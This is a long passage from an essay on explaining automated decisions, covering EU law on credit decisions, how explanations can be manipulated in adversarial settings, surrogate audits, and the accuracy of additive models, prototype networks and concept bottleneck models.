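European law goes further when a computer alone makes the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Yet Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

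The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from this duty.

Under the judgment, a company can't comply just by sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This supports the defenders' claim that readable models need explaining too. A bank that sent a refused applicant its thousand-leaf decision tree would probably not have met its duty, even though the tree shows exactly how the model decides.

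But the court objected to complexity and length, so a short scorecard might still serve as its own explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the case, omits the word "complex" and says that communicating an algorithm is not enough. That wording would count against short scorecards too, but the press release is not binding.

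The court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept a counterfactual, which would tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company can produce one from a black-box model, so the ruling doesn't force lenders to adopt interpretable models. Conditional Shapley values are a riskier way to comply, because they can attribute a result to data the model didn't use, and the customer has a right to know which data the company actually used.

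Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This may give the authority a kind of access that outside auditors have rarely had.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. Article 86 (reproduced by activeMind.legal) entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes credit assessment.

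The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it was originally 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But that delay may not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, because Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposed delay as applying to Chapter III. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that provisions the amendment didn't postpone apply from August 2026.

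If the final delay was equally narrow, the right under Article 86 already exists. A lender could reply that the rules defining high-risk systems are in Chapter III, so nobody can use that right before December 2027. A court may have to settle this. The GDPR could change too, although White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the proposed amendments are still under negotiation.

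A legal duty to explain doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the explanation. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports on 194 participants in a graduate course who designed explanations for a medical device that used machine learning. Most produced explanations that nurses and patients could not have followed. When the researchers enforced a policy on explanations, participants complied more often, but their explanations hardly improved. Like most development teams, the participants had no special training in explaining models to the public.

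### When the explainer and the applicant are opponents

The Austrian customer received information that seemed to contradict the decision against her. Three years earlier, Bordt, Raidl and colleagues had argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that people should expect little from explanations in such disputes. They consider post-hoc explanations useful in cooperative contexts such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, but pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones, such as when a bank has to explain a refusal to someone who may use the explanation against it.

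The bank doesn't need to lie. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and the model itself, and it can defend each choice as reasonable. Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom this gives it:

- In a public credit dataset with 20 features, a typical black box allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
- On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a case on which they agreed.
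- In an artificial example, changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

A bank could use the last of these effects to keep a suspicious feature, such as a postal code, out of a refusal letter.

An examiner who doubts the bank's explanation has to run the model to check it. But once she can run the model, she can ignore the explanation and test the model for discrimination directly, as the journalists in Rotterdam did.

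This argument is strong against explanations that the bank designs and nobody checks, but weaker when someone else prescribes or checks them. A regulator could prescribe the method and the reference data, which would leave the bank to choose only the model. A court could also test a counterfactual by running the model once, though the bank may still have picked the one counterfactual in a hundred that reveals least about discrimination.

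Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, and require only that the examiner design and run them. Their argument therefore allows post-hoc analysis in audits, but not reliance on the company's own account.

They also expect inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting. A bank could search through many equally accurate scorecards for the one whose reasons look most innocent. But if the bank had to publish the scorecard, a rejected applicant could at least calculate her own score and check that it led to the rejection.

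### Auditing a complex model or requiring a simple one

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, use an economic model to ask what a regulator should do when its aims differ from a lender's and it can't understand the lender's whole model. They compare two policies. The first allows only a linear model with a few features, and the regulator controls every weight. The second allows any model, but the regulator fits a small linear surrogate to its outputs and prescribes the surrogate's weights. The lender meets this requirement and otherwise makes its predictions as accurate as it can.

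Let $f$ be the prediction rule that the lender would prefer and $f^P$ the one that the regulator would prefer. The second policy is better for the regulator exactly when

$$\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-f^P-x_S^{\top}\beta)^2\bigr]\;<\;\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^P-x_T^{\top}\beta)^2\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ are the features in the surrogate and $x_T$ those in the simple model. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the surrogate misses. The right side is what the regulator loses when it squeezes its own ideal rule into a simple model.

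Suppose the regulator would lose 30 units of squared error by requiring the simple model, and the two sides' preferred rules differ by 50 units. If the surrogate captures 40 of those 50 units, the regulator loses only 10 by allowing the complex model. If the surrogate captures only 10, the regulator loses 40 by allowing the complex model and should require the simple one.

Blattner and colleagues also show that the regulator should ask for an explanation that uses the features that best predict the disagreement, whereas designers of surrogates usually try to reproduce as much of the model's behavior as possible. If the regulator wants to reduce differences between ethnic groups, these are the features that best predict group membership, even if they predict default poorly. This partly answers Rudin's fidelity objection, because a surrogate can be wrong about much of the model and still be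 the best one for an audit, provided it is right about what the regulator needs to know.

They tested the idea on about 300,000 credit records of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models were ensembles of boosted trees with 518 features, and the simple ones were linear regressions with five. The lender approved everyone whose predicted probability of repayment was at least 85%:

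| Model | Majority approval rate minus minority rate (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general surrogate | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted surrogate | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted surrogate, the approval gap almost disappeared, and the predictions were still more accurate than those of either simple model.

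In a second test, the regulator cared about losses in a bad economy. The complex model with a targeted surrogate was again better for both sides than the simple model the regulator would have chosen. But the lender did better still with a simple model of its own choosing. With the lender's weights for good and bad times, its average error works out to 0.131 with the targeted surrogate and 0.123 with its own simple model.

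The theorem assumes that the lender wants accurate predictions and has no wish to discriminate for its own sake, since a hostile lender could discriminate in the part of the model that the surrogate misses. It also assumes that the regulator knows the distribution of the data and can state what it wants, and that both sides measure their losses by squared error. If the lender and regulator differ only in which borrowers matter most to them, and the lender can fit any function accurately, the theorem gives no reason for any restriction. Someone also has to verify the surrogate, which requires access to the model. Because the surrogate is for the regulator, it gives an applicant no reason why she was refused a loan.

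The readable models in this test were also weak competitors. A linear regression with five features can fit only straight-line relationships, whereas the additive models Rudin recommends can fit curves and use many more features. If such a model came close to the regulator's ideal rule, the right side of the inequality would shrink towards zero, and the regulator would have little to gain from allowing a black box.

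## Additive models and the accuracy that simple models give up

Both camps rely on some estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model instead of a black box. Rudin's argument holds only if the loss is near zero for most high-stakes decisions, while anyone who defends building new black boxes needs it to be large enough to matter.

### Rudin's evidence

Rudin's best-known comparison is between COMPAS and her three-rule list for predicting re-arrest. Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on data from Broward County, Florida. The CORELS program found the list in under a minute and proved that no other rule list balances errors and length better on that data.

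This is a good reason for a court not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about machine learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match an ensemble of trees. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods and readable ones predicted re-arrest about equally well, under many definitions of re-arrest. Those studies bear more directly on her claim. So does the 2018 credit-scoring contest, where she reports no difference in performance between readable models and explained black boxes.

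Her New York power-grid project supports a different claim, that readability can raise accuracy. The data included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions about it. The most accurate predictors they found were sparse models built on the features that came out of this work. A benchmark on a fixed dataset can't test this claim because it leaves out the rounds of correction.

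### The set of almost equally good models

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set. In symbols, it is

$$\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \text{error}(f)\le\text{error}(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Here $f^*$ is the most accurate model available, perhaps an ensemble of boosted trees, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy we are willing to ignore. If $f^*$ is wrong in 20% of cases and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 21% of them.

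Finite data often leave this set large. With 1,000 test cases, a measured error rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the data barely distinguish a model at 20% from one at 21%. Rudin suspects large sets are common, since very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. If a set is large and its members make diverse predictions, some of them are probably close to simpler functions that may also belong to the set.

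Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, give an example of how much members of the set can differ. They trained two additive models on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. One used default settings, and the other used settings chosen partly to reduce the gap between the rates at which the model predicted high earnings for men and for women. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The models scored 0.929 and 0.928, but sex was the fourth most important feature in the first and the tenth in the second. Both models are readable, so the example shows that the set can be diverse, but it doesn't show that every set with a good black box also contains a readable model.

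### Objections to the argument

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) don't directly dispute Rudin's conclusion, but they find her account of the trade-off incomplete and misleading. They point out that she assumes, without rigorous argument, that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models. A decision tree in the set may also be too big to read. Even if a small one exists, finding it can take impractically long, because finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard.

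Crook and colleagues also doubt that analysts can always build the features a simple model needs. People recognize faces easily but can't describe how they do it in terms of pixels. Deep networks came to dominate such fields after hand-built features had performed inadequately for decades. Crook and colleagues infer that some fields contain patterns too complicated for any simple model.

Their own version of the trade-off includes development time. They argue that for some tasks, a team with a fixed amount of time can make a model more accurate only by making it harder to explain, although more time may improve both accuracy and explainability. A fair comparison would therefore give the team explaining a black box as much time as the team refining a readable model. This is a reasonable criticism of the power-grid evidence, since Rudin compares readable models that benefited from repeated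 work on the data with algorithms run on a static dataset.

Much of this is compatible with what Rudin wrote. She denies that accuracy and readability must always conflict, and Crook and colleagues claim only that they conflict for some tasks. Their examples of hidden patterns come from images, language and games, whereas her strongest claim is about tables with meaningful columns. Their point about time matters more for tables, but it applies mainly to optimal trees and rule lists, since additive models are much easier to train.

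### How an additive model learns its curves

An additive model with terms for pairs of features has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

We can plot each $f_i$ as a curve and each $f_{ij}$ as a heatmap. The function $g$ sets the scale on which the terms add up. For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is usually the log odds. Statisticians introduced these models in the 1980s, using smooth curves. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), the type of model Amsterdam used for Smart Check, builds the curves from small decision trees.

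Suppose a bank trains an EBM to predict default, and for simplicity the terms add up to the risk itself:

1. The program starts with the average risk, say 0.20, as its prediction for everyone.
2. It fits a small tree to the errors of this prediction, using only debt. The tree might find that the third of borrowers with the most debt default 10 points more often than predicted, and the rest 5 points less often.
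3. The program adds only a fraction of this correction to the debt curve. With a fraction of one tenth, the curve rises by 0.01 for high debt and falls by 0.005 for the rest.
4. It recalculates the errors, fits a small tree that uses only income, and adds a fraction of that correction to the income curve. It continues through the other features in the same way.
5. After the last feature, it returns to debt and repeats the cycle many times. The sum of all the debt trees is the debt curve.
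6. It looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error and learns a grid for each.
7. It repeats the procedure on different subsamples of the data and averages the curves.

The small steps matter when features are correlated. If the program applied the whole debt correction at once, it might use debt to correct errors that income explains equally well. Alternating between the features in small steps allows both to contribute. After training, the bank no longer needs the trees. It scores an applicant by looking up one value per feature and per pair, then adding them.

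A neural additive model replaces each curve with a small neural network that takes one feature as its only input. Gradient descent trains all the networks together, and the model adds their outputs. Nobody can read a network's weights, but plotting its output against its one input shows everything it does. *FlagGAM* (2026) lists several descendants of this design, including GAMI-Net, which adds selected interactions. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), a more recent model, GAMformer, estimates the curves in a single pass over the data, without separate training for each dataset.

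### Comparisons with boosted trees and newer networks

Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce AUROC figures for EBMs and three other methods, including XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

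The EBM matches or beats the black boxes on all three datasets, but these figures come from the documentation of InterpretML, the package that provides EBMs. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained EBMs themselves, they got 0.929, 0.887 and 0.983. The EBM's large lead over XGBoost on heart disease probably reflects a poor result for XGBoost on a small dataset, since logistic regression leads by almost as much. Even logistic regression, which is a linear model, loses almost no accuracy on two of the three datasets.

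Simple models give up more accuracy on some other datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. On three datasets, the better of a decision tree and a logistic regression came within 0.03 of XGBoost. On two more it was about 0.04 behind, and on the last two it was 0.10 and 0.19 behind. Logistic regression alone did far worse on three of the datasets, once scoring 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974. XNNTab itself, a neural network that its designers consider fully interpretable, stayed within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and was 0.06 behind on the other. The comparison includes no additive model such as an EBM, so it shows only how much accuracy the simplest models lose.

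An additive model that only matches XGBoost may now be less accurate than the best black box. *TabArena* (2025) used about 25 million training runs to compare 16 models on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. Neural networks designed for tables, and foundation models for small datasets, matched or outperformed boosted trees.

Rankings can exaggerate how far an additive model falls behind. According to *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), TabArena's official leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which reflect which model wins each comparison but not by how much. A readable model that lost every comparison by a thousandth would finish last, even though a gap that small would matter to few banks. Measuring how much accuracy a readable model gives up requires the gaps on individual datasets.

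*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) notes that most large benchmark comparisons focus on general-purpose algorithms rather than readable models. It tests 16 readable methods on the full Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of datasets. A bank can use such a study to choose which readable model to try, but it also needs to know how a black box would perform on the same data.

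Some readable models achieve their accuracy by being very large. In *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2023) predicted which Medicare patients would die or return to the hospital within 30 days. Their regression, trained on about 1.2 million hospital stays, had an AUROC of about 0.76, which they describe as competitive with XGBoost and a Bayesian neural network. But it has 3,143 yes-or-no inputs, and its weights vary between groups of patients, so a doctor could look up any weight but could not work through a prediction. Crook and colleagues warn of this problem in readable models that grow too large.

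### Pricing car insurance

Insurers have reason to want readable models because they have to justify their prices to regulators and customers. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) built a neural additive model for this purpose and tested it by predicting the number of claims on each of 163,212 Belgian car insurance policies.

They first trained ten small additive networks from different random starting points and measured how much each feature's curve varied across policies. Four features, including the policyholder's sex, had almost flat curves, so they dropped those and kept the other seven. Then they added each of the 21 possible pairs of these in turn and kept five that improved predictions on validation data, such as latitude with longitude. Finally, they retrained all twelve terms together.

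Two constraints make the curves easier to defend. The curve for the bonus-malus score, which is worse for drivers with more past claims, can only rise. The model stores this curve as a row of points joined by straight lines, and after each training step the program moves any point that is lower than the one before it. The other constraint penalizes jagged curves. For points spaced $h$ apart, the penalty for a curve $s$ grows with

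$$\sum_k\left|\frac{s(x_{k+1})-2s(x_k)+s(x_{k-1})}{h^2}\right|$$

which is zero for a straight line and large for a curve that keeps changing direction. A further penalty discourages overlap between a pair's heatmap and the single curves, which reduces the ambiguity of additive curves.

These are the errors on the test data, in hundredths, where lower is better:

| Model | Readable | Negative log-likelihood | Root mean squared error |
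|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear model | Yes | 38.03 | 36.86 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | Yes | 38.40 | 37.29 |
| EBM | Yes | 38.01 | 36.91 |
| Boosted trees | No | 37.98 | 37.06 |
| Neural network | No | 37.95 | 36.81 |
| Laub and colleagues' model | Yes | 37.88 | 36.79 |

The new model beat both black boxes, but it beat the neural network by only 0.2% on the first measure, on a single test set and without margins of error. The best and worst models differ by less than 1.4%. Whether a driver has an accident in a given year is largely chance, which no model can predict, so all the models perform similarly. The result is good evidence that this insurer could use a readable model without losing accuracy, but it only weakly supports the claim that the new model is better than the linear model insurers already use.

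### Shapley values of an additive model

So far, additive models have appeared as rivals to explained black boxes. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that the two approaches coincide when the model has no interactions. If the value function breaks the correlation between known and unknown features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

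$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$$

which is the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value, measured from the curve's average.

Suppose a bank's additive model outputs risk directly. The debt curve has a height of 0.22 at one applicant's level of debt and averages 0.10 over all applicants. Learning her debt raises the expected output by 0.12, whichever other features are already known, because their curves don't depend on her debt. SHAP averages this increase over every order in which the features could become known, so it reports +12 percentage points, the same number anyone could read off the plot.

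Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model trained with InterpretML. They used Kernel SHAP, which only approximates Shapley values, to calculate one feature's attributions, and these lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. A single attribution therefore gives only one point on the curve, and plotting many people's attributions recovers the whole curve.

The match requires SHAP to use the same scale as the curves. If the curves add up to log odds, SHAP has to explain the log odds too, because probabilities don't add up in the same way. A contribution of 0.5 to the log odds raises a risk of 10% to about 15%, but a risk of 50% to about 62%. The match can also fail under conditioning when features are correlated, as it did in the example with two credit bureaus.

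For models with interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg define $n$-Shapley values, which give a number to every group of up to $n$ features. If no interaction in the model involves more than $n$ features, these numbers are exactly the terms of an additive model. With large enough groups, any function whatever can be written in this way. The ordinary Shapley value compresses all these terms into one number per feature:

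$$\phi_i=f_i+\tfrac12\sum_j f_{ij}+\tfrac13\sum_{j<k}f_{ijk}+\dots$$

SHAP splits each interaction equally among the features involved. A purely additive model has no interactions, so SHAP and the model's curves contain the same information, and Rudin's fidelity objection fails. But people can already read that model without SHAP. The objection still holds for a black box with many interactions, because a feature's attribution doesn't show how much of it came from the feature's own curve.

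Higher-order values would show it, but they are hard to estimate. In tests on an artificial function, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely with enough samples. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken too many samples to be practical.

### Distilling a black box into an additive model

Distillation is another way to fit a surrogate, here called the student, to a black box, called the teacher. An ordinary additive credit model learns from whether past borrowers defaulted. A distilled one learns from the risks that the bank's black box assigned to them, so its curves describe the black box. Sarah Tan and colleagues developed this approach with additive students. In its simplest form, the student $g$ minimizes

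$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_k)-g(x_k)\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the teacher. The remaining error measures how much of the teacher's behavior the curves miss.

Suppose the teacher outputs 1 for applicants who have both high debt and a missed payment, and 0 for everyone else. Half of applicants have high debt, half have missed a payment, and the two are independent. The best student without a term for the pair outputs 0.75 for people with both problems, 0.25 for people with one and −0.25 for people with neither. It accounts for two thirds of the variance in the teacher's outputs but is wrong by 0.25 for every applicant. Adding a term for the pair removes the error.

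The student's curves also differ from SHAP's attributions. For someone with both problems, the student adds 0.25 for each to an average of 0.25, which totals 0.75, while the teacher's output is 1. SHAP gives each problem 0.375, which includes half of the interaction, so its total matches the teacher's output. Distillation uses the same curves for everybody and has an error that we can measure. SHAP's total is exact for each person, but the value it gives to high debt depends on that person's other features.

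Tan and colleagues also train a second additive model on the real outcomes and compare its curves with the student's. If the student's curve shows a higher risk for young borrowers and the second model's curve is flat, the black box may be penalizing youth when the data don't support it. The comparison requires only inputs, scores and outcomes, so outsiders can do it for a secret model. A curve can also follow a sudden drop in scores with age, which the linear surrogate in the COMPAS dispute could not. But the student is still a surrogate, so it can attribute an effect to a feature that the black box ignores.

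A bank can use distillation to test which side of Rudin's dilemma applies to its model. If the student predicts defaults as well as the teacher, the bank could use the student instead and would no longer need to explain the teacher. If the student predicts worse, its curves leave out something that the teacher's accuracy depends on.

### Where the cost is small and where it remains

Additive models give up the least accuracy on tables with meaningful columns, where each feature has its own effect and chance limits how well any model can predict. Data on credit, re-arrest, insurance claims and hospital readmission seem to fit this description. When the true relationship is additive, restricting a model to that form can even improve its predictions. On simulated data with little noise and only effects from single features and pairs of features, Laub and colleagues' additive network had a negative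 log-likelihood of 1.65 (lower is better), compared with 1.72 for boosted trees and 2.16 for an ordinary neural network.

A black box that uses many interactions doesn't necessarily need them. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four types of classifier on four small datasets and measured how many features a typical term involved. Additive models without interactions did fairly well on all four, though on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. A classifier that copies the answers of the most similar past cases used very high-order interactions and still tended to predict worse than the additive model.

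An additive model can fail completely when the outcome depends on three or more features jointly. If the outcome is the color of a cell in a three-dimensional checkerboard, for example, knowing one or two coordinates doesn't help predict it. Every curve and heatmap is then flat, and an EBM with terms for pairs can only guess. Few real tables look like this, but simple models did fall 0.10 and 0.19 behind on two of the *XNNTab* datasets. Images and text have no meaningful columns for a curve to describe.

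An organization can't tell from its field alone which case applies, but it can find out by fitting both kinds of model to its own data. With default settings, Liyanage and Thayasivam's EBM took about four minutes to train on the census data and under eight on the credit card data. Most of the time Crook and colleagues worry about would go into preparing good features, which could also help a black box trained on the same table.

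## Networks with interpretable parts and what the two camps now share

Curves and rule lists need inputs that are meaningful on their own, which individual pixels are not. Designers who want an interpretable image model therefore usually keep a deep network and constrain only its last steps. The network turns an image into a few quantities that people can name, such as the image's resemblance to stored examples, and a simple formula combines them into a prediction.

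Rudin and colleagues grant that a person may not understand how the network gets from the photograph to those quantities. They expect the person to confirm by eye that the network has picked out the right thing, and to follow the calculation from there. Much of the later research tests whether people can rely on that visual check.

### Prototype networks

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It identifies a bird in four steps:

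1. Convolutional layers divide the photograph into a grid and describe each location with a list of numbers.
2. The network compares every location with its stored prototypes. Each prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a training photograph, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow.
3. For each prototype, the network finds the location with the smallest squared distance $d^2$ and converts that distance into a similarity.
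4. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight, adds them up for each species, and picks the species with the highest total.

The similarity is

$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. Suppose the best match for the sparrow's head has a squared distance of 0.1, and the best match for its wing bars has a squared distance of 1. The similarities are then about 2.4 and 0.7, and if both weights are 1, the sparrow scores 3.1. Anyone can look at the matched patches and check the sum.

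Chen, Rudin and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate on bird photographs than the same network without prototypes. Rudin and colleagues later listed it among the techniques that "do not sacrifice accuracy", which is slightly too strong.

The convolutional layers stay opaque, and they determine which patches count as similar. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found that specially crafted changes to a photograph, or just JPEG compression, could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons. The network may score two patches as dissimilar when they look alike to a person, or as similar when they look different.

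Rudin's fidelity objection doesn't apply here, because the matched patches show a comparison that the network made. But a person who sees two similar heads will assume that the network matched them as heads, when it may have matched their color or traces of compression. Rudin and colleagues say that such networks don't need SHAP because they show which part of the image matters and how the network uses it. Hoffmann's result casts doubt on whether they show how the network uses that part. Rudin and colleagues also mention a method by Nauta and colleagues that explains which visual characteristics a prototype responds to, so at least some researchers found that prototypes needed explaining.

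Doctors can help choose what the prototypes represent. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote 2023) describes a prototype network by Barnett, Rudin and colleagues that predicts whether a breast lesion is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training mammograms, and training penalized the network for using anything irrelevant. The network's AUROC was about seven points lower than the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that this doesn't show how an unconstrained network would have done, which is needed to measure how much performance is lost by making a network interpretable.

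### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then decides from those alone:

$$x\;\xrightarrow{\ \phi\ }\;\hat c\;\xrightarrow{\ \psi\ }\;\hat y$$

For a photograph $x$, the deep network $\phi$ might output 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.1 for "red wing". The label predictor $\psi$, often just a weighted sum, uses these scores to predict the species. People can read $\psi$ but not $\phi$. A bird expert who sees that the beak is straight can set the "curved beak" score to 0 and rerun $\psi$, so the design is meant to allow correction as well as explanation.

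Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020 and tested them on CUB, a collection of bird photographs that is now the standard benchmark. Their bottleneck model identified about 80% of birds correctly, compared with just over 82% for an ordinary network. When they trained the two parts separately, so that $\phi$ learned only to predict concepts, accuracy fell to about 76%.

That drop hints at a problem that researchers call leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have curved beaks, and "curved beak" is the only concept. A label predictor that used only whether the beak is curved would be right half the time. But if the network outputs 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other, the label predictor can use the scores to separate the species perfectly. The scores correctly indicate that every bird has a curved beak, but they also encode its species.

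*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage formally:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $\hat C_i$ is the model's representation of concept $i$, $C_i$ is the concept's true value, and $Y$ is the label. In the example, the score carries one bit of information about the species and the true value carries none. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that graded scores can carry information about the label in this way.

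Leakage also undermines correction. An expert who confirms that each bird's beak is curved might set every score to 1. The label predictor has learned that high scores mean the first species, so it assigns every bird to that species, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that correcting a leaky model can lower its accuracy for this reason.

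### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

A model can also score a concept correctly for the wrong reason. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for individual concepts, and the maps for wing pattern and leg color covered the whole bird. These examples were only illustrative, and saliency maps can mislead, but later tests suggest the same problem. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang and colleagues checked whether each concept's map peaked near the right body part, and that most concepts in standard bottleneck models failed this test across eight networks.

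Saralajew and colleagues trace part of the problem to the labels. One person annotated each photograph, and to reduce mistakes, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, giving every photograph of that species the same 112 concept labels. A bird whose legs are hidden may still have a label for leg color. These shared labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that scores well above 82% on the shared labels is probably recognizing the species and inferring the concepts from it, so very high concept accuracy is a warning sign on this benchmark.

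To find out how much the concepts can explain, the researchers trained classifiers on the human annotations alone. They then used probes to measure how well the concept scores of different networks could identify the species:

| Information used to identify the species | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human concept annotations for each photograph | 37.5% |
| Concept scores from an ordinary deep network | 72% |
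| Concept scores from a network limited to small image patches | 43% |

The first figure is only an approximate upper limit, because the annotations contain mistakes and a network may detect shades of color that a yes-or-no label can't record. But most of the gap disappeared when the researchers limited the network to small patches of the image, so most of the extra information came from features spread across it.

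Small patches did not completely solve the problem. Each score came from one patch, so the researchers could see exactly where the evidence was, and they found that scores for concepts about the body, wings and tail often relied on the head. Such a model accurately shows which patch it used, even when that patch doesn't contain the part the concept describes.

### Repairs that close one leak and open another

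The simplest fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor uses it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes this design to Havasi and colleagues. Rounding works in the example with two curved beaks because both birds get a 1. It is not enough on CUB, where each species has its own pattern of 112 labels, because a network can recognize the species first and then reproduce its pattern.

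Other researchers let the model use information beyond the named concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal to add unnamed concepts, so that the extra information doesn't have to be encoded in the named ones. Concept embedding models replace each score with a list of numbers, which usually improves accuracy. Both changes give the label predictor information that a person can't read. Saralajew and colleagues found that they could not reconstruct an embedding model's predictions from its visible scores. Covering the relevant part of the bird also barely changed those scores.

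A low leakage figure can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more each predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does, using one training run per design:

| Design | Extra information about the label |
|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 |

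The energy-based model looks best only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so nothing has leaked into them.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* limits which concepts may influence each other and the label, and reports that this reduces leakage. But someone has to know the right connections beforehand, which is easier when classifying birds than when diagnosing a poorly understood disease.

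Espinosa Zarlenga argues, and Saralajew and colleagues agree, that a model may need some leakage when its list of concepts is incomplete. That is reasonable if accuracy is the aim, but a hospital that bought the model for its readable concepts would still want to know how much of each diagnosis comes from information outside the list.

### B-cos networks

Moritz Böhle and colleagues designed B-cos networks (2022), which constrain the calculation in every layer so that the whole network reduces to a linear map for each image. These networks have no list of concepts or prototypes.

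An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. A B-cos unit first scales its weights to length 1, then shrinks its output when the inputs and weights point in different directions:

$$\text{output}=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^{\top}x$$

$\hat w$ is the scaled weight vector, and $B$ sets how strongly the unit penalizes poor alignment. For any one image, the cosine is just a number, so the unit acts like a linear one with smaller weights. Multiplying the effective weights of all the layers gives a single matrix:

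$$f(x)=W(x)\,x$$

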